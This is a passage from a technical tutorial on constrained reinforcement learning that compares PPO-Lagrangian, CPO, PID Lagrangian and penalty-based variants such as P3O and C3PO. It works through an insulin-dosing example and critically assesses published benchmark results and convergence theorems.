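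A penalty that is too heavy often teaches an agent to do nothing. Tessler and colleagues suspect that the risk is greatest early in training, when the agent earns little reward and a large penalty outweighs it. Doing nothing is harmless for a robot that stands still, but an insulin agent that does nothing withholds insulin, so it receives almost no penalty for low glucose while its patient drifts towards ketoacidosis. If the penalty is too light, the agent gains by giving larger doses whenever the reward for flatter glucose after meals exceeds the penalty for the lows that follow.

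### From a fixed weight to a learned one

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost per episode, and $d$ the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier $\lambda$ that changes during training. (From here on, $\lambda$ means the multiplier and not the GAE setting.) The *Lagrangian* combines them:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

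and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\pi,\lambda)$$

The inner minimisation finds the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest for each policy. If the policy exceeds the limit, $J_C - d$ is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy is within the limit, the smallest value of $L$ is the return, which $\lambda = 0$ gives. The outer maximisation therefore rules out every policy that exceeds the limit and picks the one with the highest return from the rest, as the constrained problem in the first section requires.

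In the earlier toy example with a cautious and an aggressive dosing plan, the right multiplier is 4/3, the penalty at which the two plans tie. $L$ is then 68 for both, which matches the 68% time in range of the best mixture. But when the plans tie, maximizing $L$ does not favor that mixture over any other, which is one reason constrained training can oscillate.

The algorithm can't solve the inner and outer problems exactly, so it alternates between improving the policy for a while with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$.

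**The policy step.** With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant. It has no effect on which action is better, as *SoNIC* (2024), a paper on robots that move among people, explains. What remains is $J_R - \lambda J_C$, so PPO needs an advantage that combines reward and cost:

$$\hat A_t = \frac{\hat A^R_t - \lambda\,\hat A^C_t}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\hat A^R_t$ is the usual reward advantage. The cost advantage, $\hat A^C_t$, is positive if the action leads to more cost than the policy's average action in that state. To estimate it, the algorithm trains a second critic to predict future cost and applies generalised advantage estimation to the costs, as it does to the rewards.

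RCPO trains only one critic, on the penalised reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, so every change in $\lambda$ makes that critic's predictions out of date. With two critics, a new $\lambda$ only changes how the algorithm combines their estimates.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ turns the formula into a weighted average. At $\lambda = 1$, reward and cost count equally, and at $\lambda = 9$, cost has 90% of the weight. Without the division, a large multiplier would also make the updates larger. *SoNIC* includes the division to stabilise training. The division never changes the sign of an advantage, and it has no effect on the clipped objective if the code normalises the combined advantages afterwards. Some versions leave it out, including the one in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

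**The multiplier step.** The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so the algorithm lowers $L$ by moving $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat J_C$ is the average total cost of recently completed episodes. The maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe events.

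### A worked example

Suppose a designer allows 5 low readings a day and the current policy causes 9. The step size is 0.05 and the multiplier starts at 0.4. After one batch it becomes $0.4 + 0.05 \times (9-5) = 0.6$. If the next batch also averages 9 low readings, the multiplier rises to 0.8.

In one state, shortly after a meal, a certain dose has a reward advantage of 2 because it flattens the rise in glucose. It also has a cost advantage of 3 because it tends to cause low readings later in the afternoon.

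| Multiplier | Combined advantage | Effect on the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (2 − 1.2) / 1.4 = 0.57 | more likely |
| 0.6 | (2 − 1.8) / 1.6 = 0.13 | slightly more likely |
| 0.8 | (2 − 2.4) / 1.8 = −0.22 | less likely |

The estimated effects of the dose are the same in every row. Only the penalty for a low reading changes, and the agent starts to avoid the dose once the multiplier exceeds 2/3.

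If the policy improves to 3 low readings a day, the multiplier falls by 0.1 per batch. After two batches it is back at 0.6, and the dose looks worthwhile again. The multiplier can rise much faster than it falls. A batch with 60 low readings a day would raise it by 2.75, but a batch with none, the best possible result, would lower it by only 0.25.

The same scheme handles several limits. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each cost its own advantage and multiplier. An insulin agent could have one multiplier for readings below 70 mg/dL and another for readings below 54, so a policy that causes few but severe lows would still be penalized.

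### What changes in the training loop

PPO's loop from the previous section needs four additions:

```
1. COLLECT
       also record the cost c_t of every step

2. ESTIMATE ADVANTAGES
       A_R ← advantage from the rewards and the reward critic
       A_C ← advantage from the costs and the cost critic
       Â   ← (A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ)

3. LEARN
       take clipped PPO steps with Â, as before
       train the cost critic as well as the reward critic

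4. ADJUST THE MULTIPLIER
       J_C ← average total cost of the completed episodes
       λ   ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

5. DISCARD the data
```

Steps 2 and 4 can use different costs. A critic learns most easily from discounted sums, but the insulin agent's limit is on the number of low readings per day. Tessler and colleagues handle this mismatch by using the discounted cost only to guide the policy and updating the multiplier from the original constraint.

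They also proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit under certain conditions. The critic must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that each learns while the slower ones stay nearly fixed. In addition, if no small change to a policy can reduce its guiding cost, that policy must already meet the limit. The theorem covers only the policy that training converges to, so policies during training can still exceed the limit.

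In practice, researchers don't follow these conditions closely. In Tessler and colleagues' robot experiments, the critic's learning rate was half the policy's. In the ICLR Blogposts version, the multiplier learned faster than the policy, and the robot still learned to run within its torque limit. Some implementations also cap the multiplier. If the cap is too low, the multiplier stays at the cap and acts as a fixed penalty again.

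### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, builds the limit into every update. It extends TRPO, the trust region method that preceded PPO. For each update, CPO looks for the policy that maximises the surrogate objective while meeting two conditions:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^C\big] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \delta$$

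The left-hand side of the first condition is the current policy's discounted cost plus the predicted change in that cost. The second condition is TRPO's usual limit on how far the policy can move.

When the policy has 9 low readings a day and the limit is 5, PPO-Lagrangian raises the penalty for a low reading by 0.2 and continues training. CPO instead searches the trust region for a policy that it predicts will meet the limit immediately. If there is none, it ignores the reward for that update and only reduces low readings. CPO also has a multiplier, but it calculates a new one from scratch at every update, so there is no delay while an old value adjusts.

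Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 whatever the agent does, so the bound is empty once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.07. Like TRPO's guarantee, it explains the design of the algorithm better than it protects anyone.

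In experiments, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region updates, on tasks such as running in a circle or collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit through most of training, whereas the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the Lagrangian method within the limit but could greatly reduce its return.

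### The Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, a larger comparison reversed that result. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout of the hazards changes at random in every episode. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 environments with constraints.

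Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps and trained each algorithm with three seeds per environment. The two simpler robots, Point and Car, trained for 10 million steps, and the four-legged Doggo trained for 100 million. The table shows averages over all 18 environments as percentages of the results for unconstrained PPO.

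| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO, no constraint | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |

Compared with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian removed over 97% of the cost above the safety limit but kept only a quarter of the return. CPO removed 41% of the excess cost and kept 78% of the return. If the limit were 25 unsafe steps per episode and plain PPO ended at 125, these scores would correspond to about 28 steps for PPO-Lagrangian and 84 for CPO.

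Ray and colleagues say that this contradicts the 2017 paper, and Achiam co-wrote both papers. They blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder. They also left out the original CPO's learned predictor of unsafe states, which gives the agent a margin of safety. This omission probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since CPO nearly met its limits without the predictor in 2017.

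The averages don't show that PPO-Lagrangian failed on Doggo, the hardest robot. It ended with about 2% of plain PPO's excess cost but none of its return. It stayed close to the limit but learned nothing useful, much like an agent whose fixed penalty is too heavy. Learning the multiplier removes the need to guess a penalty weight, but it doesn't guarantee a policy that is both safe and useful.

The results also give little reason to prefer PPO to TRPO as the base algorithm. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return and a smaller final excess, though its average cost during training was slightly higher. With the Point robot, it kept 56.5% of plain PPO's return, compared with 34.8% for PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison is inconclusive because it used only three seeds and hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warn that their tuning may not show any algorithm at its best. PPO-Lagrangian is still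 a common baseline. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, includes it, and newer variants such as *PPO-EAL* (2026) modify the same scheme.

### Reasons for choosing PPO

The best reason for choosing PPO is its simplicity. The ICLR Blogposts article adds a learned penalty to a standard PPO library by recording the costs, subtracting the weighted cost in the advantage calculation and updating the multiplier after each batch. CPO requires second derivatives, a small optimisation problem at every update and a check on the result. Mistakes are easier to find in simple code, which is an advantage in a medical device.

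PPO also works with many kinds of action. Tessler and colleagues chose it because their robots' torques are continuous. A treatment agent may have to choose both a drug (a discrete action) and a dose (a continuous one), and one PPO network can output both.

PPO's ordinary settings need little tuning because they transfer fairly well between tasks, but the safety constraint adds others, including the multiplier's starting value, its step size and sometimes a cap. PPO's record on unconstrained tasks doesn't show how well default values for these added settings will work.

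Dong, Chen and Peng (2026) argue for PPO in *Closed-Loop digital therapeutics empowered by deep reinforcement learning and wearable sensing*, where they trained an agent to adjust exercise programmes after knee ligament surgery. The agent worked only with simulated patients. It receives 52 numbers drawn from sensors, symptoms and the patient's history, then chooses a type of training, changes the intensity by up to 50% and decides whether to introduce harder exercises.

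Dong and colleagues chose PPO for its "training stability and sample efficiency", and say that it has succeeded in medical tasks that require safe decisions. As one example, they say a PPO policy improved drug dosing for patients with obesity by 37–39%, citing Cloyd, Macedone and colleagues (2024). But *A Quality Initiative to Improve Appropriate Medication Dosing in Pediatric Patients* describes a children's hospital that changed the default weight in its electronic prescribing system, after which appropriate dosing rose from 37% to 83.4%. The project didn't use PPO or any other kind of reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence that they improve dosing.

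The agent has no cost limit either. Its reward subtracts a fixed 10 points if pain rises by more than 2 on a standard scale or if the patient's gait becomes too uneven. Dong and colleagues searched over possible weights with 200 virtual patients and asked two senior surgeons to help choose among the best. The reward also adds half a point for each point of predicted improvement over the next four weeks, on a 100-point scale of knee function. Unless the code rescales that prediction, a predicted gain of 20 points adds 10 to the reward and cancels the penalty, although Dong and colleagues say the penalty is ten times larger than any progress reward the agent can earn in one cycle.

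In tests on 500 new virtual patients, the agent caused re-injury in 2.8% of cases, compared with 7.0% under a fixed aggressive programme. The abstract calls this a 40% reduction, but it is 60%. This is a good result within the simulator, but the 2.8% rate resulted from the balance between the reward weights, and nobody chose it. With a constraint, the surgeons could have set a maximum re-injury rate, and the algorithm would have searched for the weight needed to meet it.

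### Small updates and harm to patients

Stability is the most misleading of the usual reasons for choosing PPO, because it is easily mistaken for safety. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and Tan, 2020) showed that clipping only loosely restrains the policy. More importantly, the probability ratio measures only change from the old policy and contains no information about the patient.

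If a harmful dose earns more reward, PPO will still move towards it in small steps. Small steps help to preserve a policy that is already safe, but they can also delay the correction of a dangerous one. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose half the time in some state, and the multiplier has just risen enough to make PPO reduce that probability. If each batch lowers the probability by 20%, the policy needs 11 batches to bring it below 5%. If there is only one patient and each batch takes about a week to collect, that patient is exposed to the risk for about 11 weeks.

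PPO is more sample-efficient than the plain policy gradient, meaning that it learns more from each batch of data, but unlike off-policy methods it can't reuse old batches. *Proximal Policy Optimization With Advantage Reuse Competition* (2024) lists sample inefficiency as a weakness of PPO, and Gan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Off-policy Proximal Policy Optimization*, developed an extension because ordinary PPO makes poor use of data from other policies.

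Dong and colleagues' agent trained for 2 million steps. If each step is a three-day exercise prescription, that comes to more than 16,000 patient-years.

This need for data is a more serious problem when there are safety constraints. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that don't store past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Even if an insulin agent held low readings to a limit of 11 a day from its first day, it would cause about 380,000 of them over 10 million training steps, the number they used for their simpler robots.

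## Why can constrained PPO still break its safety limit?

PPO-Lagrangian can break its limit for four reasons. The multiplier reacts late when cost rises. The limit applies to an average, so it can be met even when a few patients are seriously harmed. The critic that predicts cost is least reliable for rare events. The agent also has to cause some harm before it can learn to avoid it. Most newer algorithms are designed to fix the multiplier's delay, but they leave the other three problems largely unchanged.

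### The multiplier reacts late

The multiplier rises after every batch whose cost exceeds the limit, so it is highest just as cost gets back to the limit. The policy therefore keeps getting more cautious even after cost has reached the limit. Cost falls well below the limit, the multiplier comes down, and the policy starts taking risks again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a standard problem in control engineering. The multiplier is a step size times the running total of past excess cost. Engineers call this integral control, and badly tuned integral controllers oscillate.

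A toy model shows why. Let $x$ be the excess cost in low readings a day. Let $y$ be the multiplier's distance from its equilibrium, the value at which cost would stay at the limit. At each update the policy responds to the multiplier, and then the multiplier adds the new excess:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - y, \qquad y_{\text{next}} = y + x_{\text{next}}$$

Suppose the limit is 11 low readings a day, the policy causes 15, and the multiplier starts at its equilibrium.

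| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess cost $x$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Multiplier's deviation $y$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Excess cost with damping | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.625 | 0.44 |

Without damping, the cycle repeats every six updates indefinitely. The average over a cycle is exactly 11 low readings a day, but the finished policy causes 7 a day if training stops after update 3 and 15 if it stops after update 6.

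In the last row, the policy responds to $y + 0.5x$ instead of $y$. The current excess now affects the policy immediately, as well as later through the running total, and the swings shrink by about 30% per update.

In continuous time, the undamped toy is a spring without friction, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag in a real training run. Real policies have some friction of their own. If $g$ is the cost minus the limit and $\alpha$ is the multiplier's step size, the policy's parameters approximately follow

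$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \alpha\, g(\theta)\,\nabla g(\theta) = 0$$

The matrix $A$ acts as the friction and depends on how the reward and cost curve around the current policy. If $A$ is positive definite, meaning it slows movement in every direction, training settles at a policy that meets the limit, though it may oscillate on the way. Responding to the current excess adds a term to $A$ that can only increase the friction.

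Stooke and colleagues' full rule is *PID control*, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$\Delta = \hat J_C - d, \qquad \partial = \max(0,\ \hat J_C - \hat J_{C,\text{prev}}), \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I + \Delta)$$

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost. The designer chooses the three weights $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard multiplier. The derivative term is zero when cost falls, so it resists a rise without slowing an improvement.

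In the previous section's example, the limit was 5 low readings a day, the policy caused 9, and the multiplier rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The dose remains worthwhile until the multiplier exceeds 2/3, so this increase was too small to discourage it. If the batch before had 6 low readings and $K_P$ and $K_D$ are both 0.1, PID control adds 0.4 for the current excess and 0.3 for the rise from 6 to 9 readings. The multiplier then reaches 1.3, and the dose immediately becomes less likely. If the next batch has 5 low readings, both additions disappear and the multiplier returns to 0.6.

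Stooke and colleagues added this rule to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. The standard multiplier produced oscillations or a slow overshoot in most environments. Increasing its step size removed the oscillations but lowered the return, because the multiplier swung between extremes and the agent had little chance to learn the task. In all four environments they studied in detail, adding the proportional term reduced total excess cost over training for all but the largest step sizes, and the return stayed fairly high. In another test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

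PID control has three weights to tune, and their best values depend on the scale of the reward. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 10, training behaved as if they had divided the controller's settings by 10. They largely fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. Without this correction, a team that rescaled the glucose reward for an insulin-dosing agent would also change how quickly the agent reacts to hypoglycaemia.

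Later results with PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and a standard Lagrangian method based on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that both the standard and the PID multiplier need retuning for each environment, so it proposes another controller.

Recent evidence on the multiplier's size supports the same conclusion, though it comes from a different kind of agent that adapts using a record of its earlier episodes. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that kept at least 75% of the unconstrained return. In one driving task, none of the eight met that threshold.

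Making the multiplier respond perfectly would not help either. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the exact solution for a standard multiplier is zero when cost is below the limit and as large as the designer allows when cost is above it.

### The limit holds only on average

Suppose 100 patients use the agent for a day. Ninety-five have no low readings and five have 100 each, which is more than eight hours below 70 mg/dL. The mean is 5, so the agent exactly meets a limit of 5 and the multiplier doesn't change. The same five patients may be affected every day, for example because their kidneys clear insulin slowly.

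Small batches make this worse. If each batch contains 40 patients drawn at random, about 13% of batches include none of the five. The measured cost is then zero, and the multiplier falls.

One alternative is to limit the probability of harm, for example by requiring that at most 1% of patients have more than 5 low readings. The policy above fails this test because 5% of patients have more than 5. But this kind of limit treats a patient with 6 low readings the same as one with 100.

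A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost among the worst-affected share of patients, takes severity into account. In the example, the CVaR for the worst 5% is 100. *Saute RL* compared such a limit with several others on a task where a simulated car must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Its own method adds the remaining cost budget to the state and is designed to keep almost every episode within the budget.

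| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control had a lower mean than TRPO-Lagrangian but a worse 99th percentile. A hospital that looked only at averages would see PID control as the safer of the two. The stricter methods had little effect on task performance here, since task scores ranged only from 2.7 to 3.0.

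The drawbacks may be much greater in medicine. A batch of 100 patients contains only one from the worst 1%, so estimating that tail well takes many more patients than estimating a mean. A limit for every patient may also be impossible to meet. Some people will have low glucose readings after exercise or during illness whatever the agent does, and an agent that tries to prevent all of them will withhold insulin and leave glucose too high.

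Designers can also set a limit for each state and use a second network to output a different multiplier for each state. But such a network amplifies the oscillations of ordinary Lagrangian training, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) limit the worst-case cost instead, mainly to protect agents from an attacker who tampers with their sensors.

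A simpler compromise would be a separate limit and multiplier for each group of patients, such as frail patients or those with kidney disease. This protects the groups the designer thought of in advance, but each multiplier is then based on less data.

### The cost critic misses rare events

PPO-Lagrangian relies on its cost critic to predict how many low readings will follow from a state. Suppose an evening dose after exercise leads to a night with 50 low readings once in 1,000 evenings. The expected cost is 0.05. A batch with 200 such evenings has an 82% chance of containing no bad night, in which case the dose looks harmless. If the batch contains one bad night, the average cost is 0.25, five times too high.

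Insulin's delayed effect adds to the problem. When a dose causes low blood sugar several hours later, PPO attributes almost none of that harm to the dose unless the critic has already learned to predict it.

A larger multiplier can't correct this, because it only scales the estimated cost advantage. If that estimate is zero, a multiplier of 100 still adds no penalty. The multiplier depends on measured costs, so it keeps rising while the lows at night continue. The agent then becomes more cautious with the doses that the critic does estimate to be risky. It could give too little insulin at lunch because of lows it causes at night.

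PPO's use of fresh data helps with biased value estimates, which *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists as a weakness of off-policy methods. But fresh data don't make rare events more common. In a simulator, the designer can start extra episodes in dangerous states, but then has to correct for those extra episodes when measuring the average cost.

### Learning requires unsafe trials

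An agent that starts with a random policy has to give too much insulin before it learns that insulin can cause harm. For the same reason, PPO-Lagrangian's low final cost in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym comparison leaves out most of the harm, which came earlier in training.

Constrained PPO can still break its safety limit after it has learned a safe policy. PPO discards old data, so once the policy rarely reaches dangerous states, the cost critic has few recent examples of them to train on, and its predictions for those states can drift.

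*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. *Safe exploration* means staying within the limit throughout training, while *safe convergence* requires only the final policy to meet it. Safe convergence is enough if all training takes place in a simulator, but an agent that learns on patients needs safe exploration.

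Some methods offer formal safety guarantees during training, but *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* notes that these often require a policy that is already safe at the start. That requirement is reasonable for insulin, since a designer could start with an established dosing rule. The agent would still have to try doses that differ from the rule, and it can't identify the dangerous ones beforehand.

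### Newer ways to penalise cost

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Their algorithm, P3O, maximises

$$\text{predicted return} - \kappa\,\max(0,\ \text{predicted cost} - d)$$

and clips both predictions as PPO does. Because the penalty depends on the current excess and not on a running total, there is no multiplier to lag behind.

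In the earlier example with two dosing plans and a limit of 11 low readings a day, no ordinary penalty made the best mixture score higher than both plans. But with P3O's penalty and $\kappa = 2$, the mixture scores highest, at 68. The cautious plan scores 60, and the aggressive plan scores 80 − 2 × 9 = 62 because it exceeds the limit by 9.

This works for any $\kappa$ above 4/3, the correct multiplier for the example. At exactly 4/3, the aggressive plan also scores 68, although Zhang and colleagues say that $\kappa$ can equal the correct multiplier, and *CSPO* (2026) repeats this. Milosevic and colleagues' general proof requires $\kappa$ to be strictly larger. In practice, nobody knows the correct multiplier in advance, and a very large $\kappa$ amplifies errors in the predicted cost.

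Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks, with five seeds each. When a four-legged robot had to run in a circle, P3O earned 34% more reward and had a cost of 46 against a limit of 50, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost was only 28. When the task was to gather apples and avoid bombs, P3O earned 31% more reward, but its cost of 0.51 slightly exceeded the limit of 0.5, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.48. PPO-Lagrangian's final policies therefore stayed within both limits but were too cautious, although its results fluctuated most during training.

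C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues' algorithm, makes the policy approach the limit gradually. In each update, the penalty starts once the predicted cost has risen by a small share of the gap between the current cost and the limit. With the 5% share used in their experiments, an insulin policy that causes 1 low reading a day under a limit of 11 could rise to 1.5 without penalty, then to 1.975. At that rate, the gap halves in about 14 updates. If the policy is already over the limit, C3PO applies the same penalty as P3O.

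The researchers tested C3PO on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. Each cell gives the final reward, then the final cost.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,210, 28.9 | 3,205, 26.2 | 3,043, 15.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,033, 23.2 | 3,036, 26.5 | 2,458, 13.3 |
| Humanoid | 5,814, 12.7 | 5,877, 20.3 | 5,389, 1.2 |
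| Hopper | 240, 38.8 | 1,657, 18.6 | 1,674, 9.9 |
| CarButton | 0.3, 39.2 | −1.2, 23.8 | 2.3, 53.4 |
| PointGoal | 9.4, 22.5 | 6.1, 21.8 | 23.8, 37.9 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.9, 31.7 | 8.1, 33.3 | 25.9, 5.0 |
| PointPush | 0.6, 18.2 | 1.0, 22.8 | 4.5, 20.2 |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four tasks, PID control on three and C3PO on two. But both of C3PO's failures were large, and on CarButton its cost was more than twice the limit. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction of "strict feasibility during training" and reliable feasibility at the end. C3PO is clearly better on Hopper and PointPush. On PointGoal, it achieved its much higher reward by exceeding the limit.

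Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also act before the policy reaches the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, uses P3O's penalty above the limit and adds a small bonus below it. If $x$ is the predicted excess, the penalty is proportional to

$$x \ \text{ if } x \ge 0, \qquad \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) \ \text{ if } x < 0$$

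Avoiding one more low reading is worth almost as much just below the limit as above it. The benefit fades further below the limit, so the agent gains little from extreme caution. This partly addresses the complaint that a constrained agent gets no credit for doing better than its limit.

The bonus also changes which policy is best. In the dosing example, with Hazra and colleagues' penalty weight of 20 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the best mixture has about 9.6 low readings a day instead of 11, and 66% time in range instead of 68%. This contradicts their claim that IP3O has the same best policies as the original constrained problem if the penalty weight is large enough, though their appendix acknowledges that the penalty restricts the achievable reward. A safety margin like this may be welcome in a medical agent, but the designer should know about it.

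In tests on three groups of simulated tasks, IP3O had the lowest violations overall in two groups and came close to the best method in the third. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian consists of training curves. Hazra and colleagues used a different $\alpha$ for each group, and when they lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1 on two robots, reward rose but violations became frequent. IP3O therefore replaces a sensitive multiplier with $\alpha$, which is also a sensitive setting.

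*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, using a logarithmic penalty that grows steeply as the policy nears its limit.

*PPO-EAL* keeps the learned multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the excess:

$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max(0,\ J_C - d)^2$$

Above the limit, the effective weight on cost is $\lambda + \beta\,(J_C - d)$. This is the same kind of damping as in the toy model, where the policy responded to $y + 0.5x$. A second version also adds a multiple of the latest change in cost to the multiplier at each update. The paper calls this momentum, but its effect is close to that of Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, because these changes add up to the total change in cost since training began.

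In the paper's results, PPO-Lagrangian also met the safety limits on all four simulated robot tasks. The momentum version earned less than 2% more reward on three of them and 81% more on the fourth, in which a robot arm had to reach a target position.

These comparisons use one default seed. When the walking robot was trained with five seeds, the basic version clearly met all its limits only with the default seed, and the momentum version did so with two seeds. Agents trained with penalties 50 or 100 times the default also broke a limit, although the theory only requires the penalty to be large enough.

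The researchers then tested the algorithm on a real robot arm that assembles gears. Over 20 trials, the basic version succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 30% for PPO without a constraint. In successful trials, the average peak force fell from 53 newtons without the constraint to 29 with the basic version and 22 with momentum, still above the safety threshold of 15 newtons. The constraint limited only how often the force exceeded the threshold, so it allowed brief peaks well above 15 newtons. The paper calls such limits "soft constraints" and proposes adding a shield.

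### What the convergence theorems leave out

Several of these papers prove theorems, but none of the theorems guarantees that an agent stays within its limit while it learns.

The results for P3O and C3PO show that the penalised and constrained problems have the same best policies if $\kappa$ is large enough. They don't show that a neural network will find one of those policies after a few gradient steps on a noisy batch. Zhang and colleagues also prove that exact updates would never break the limit, but PPO's updates are approximate because its data come from the old policy. The resulting error can grow in proportion to $\kappa$ and to the square root of the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

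The theorem for *PPO-EAL* describes where training ends up after infinitely many updates. It assumes, among other things, that some policy meets the limits, that returns and costs change smoothly with the policy, and that the gradient estimates are right on average apart from a bounded error due to PPO's approximations. The step sizes must shrink towards zero, the multiplier's faster than the policy's. The proof also assumes that an idealised version of training can settle only at points that meet the limits, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Even under these assumptions, training is only certain to end near such a point, unless PPO's approximation error disappears.

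Tessler and colleagues' proof also requires a slow multiplier, which can make training more dangerous. Stooke and colleagues point out that the policy may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect. Suppose the insulin agent causes 9 low readings a day under a limit of 5, and will change its behaviour only when the multiplier reaches 2/3. Starting from zero, the multiplier takes 4 batches to get there with a step size of 0.05, but 167 with a step size of 0.001. Each batch in Stooke and colleagues' experiments had 13,312 steps, or about 46 days of insulin dosing, so the theorem would still hold even though the slower multiplier allowed roughly 31,000 excess low readings before the agent changed its behaviour.

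## Why can PPO training collapse or differ from run to run?

PPO can learn a good policy and then lose it, and two runs of the same code can end with very different results, with or without a safety constraint. Clipping is meant to prevent destructive updates, but it only loosely limits how much the policy changes. The policy network can also lose its ability to distinguish between states, or settle on one action before it has tried the alternatives. Much of the remaining difference between runs comes from chance and from implementation details that papers often omit.

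### How a policy gets past the clip

Clipping takes effect only after a probability ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Every ratio is still 1 at the first gradient step of each batch, so clipping has no effect on that step. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that the length of this step depends on how steep the objective is, so it can move the policy arbitrarily far from the old one.

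Suppose the insulin agent draws its doses from a bell curve centred on 1.0 unit with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a recorded dose of 1.1 units has an advantage of 1. The gradient for the centre is $(1.1 - 1.0)/0.1^2 = 10$, so a step size of 0.01 moves the centre to 1.1. That single step raises the ratio for the recorded dose from 1 to 1.65. The dose's gradient is now zero, so it stops moving the policy further but doesn't reverse the step.

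With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a recorded dose of 1.5 units, the same step size would move the centre by only 0.02 units and change the ratio to only 1.04. A step size that is safe early in training, when the curve is wide, can therefore be too large later. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

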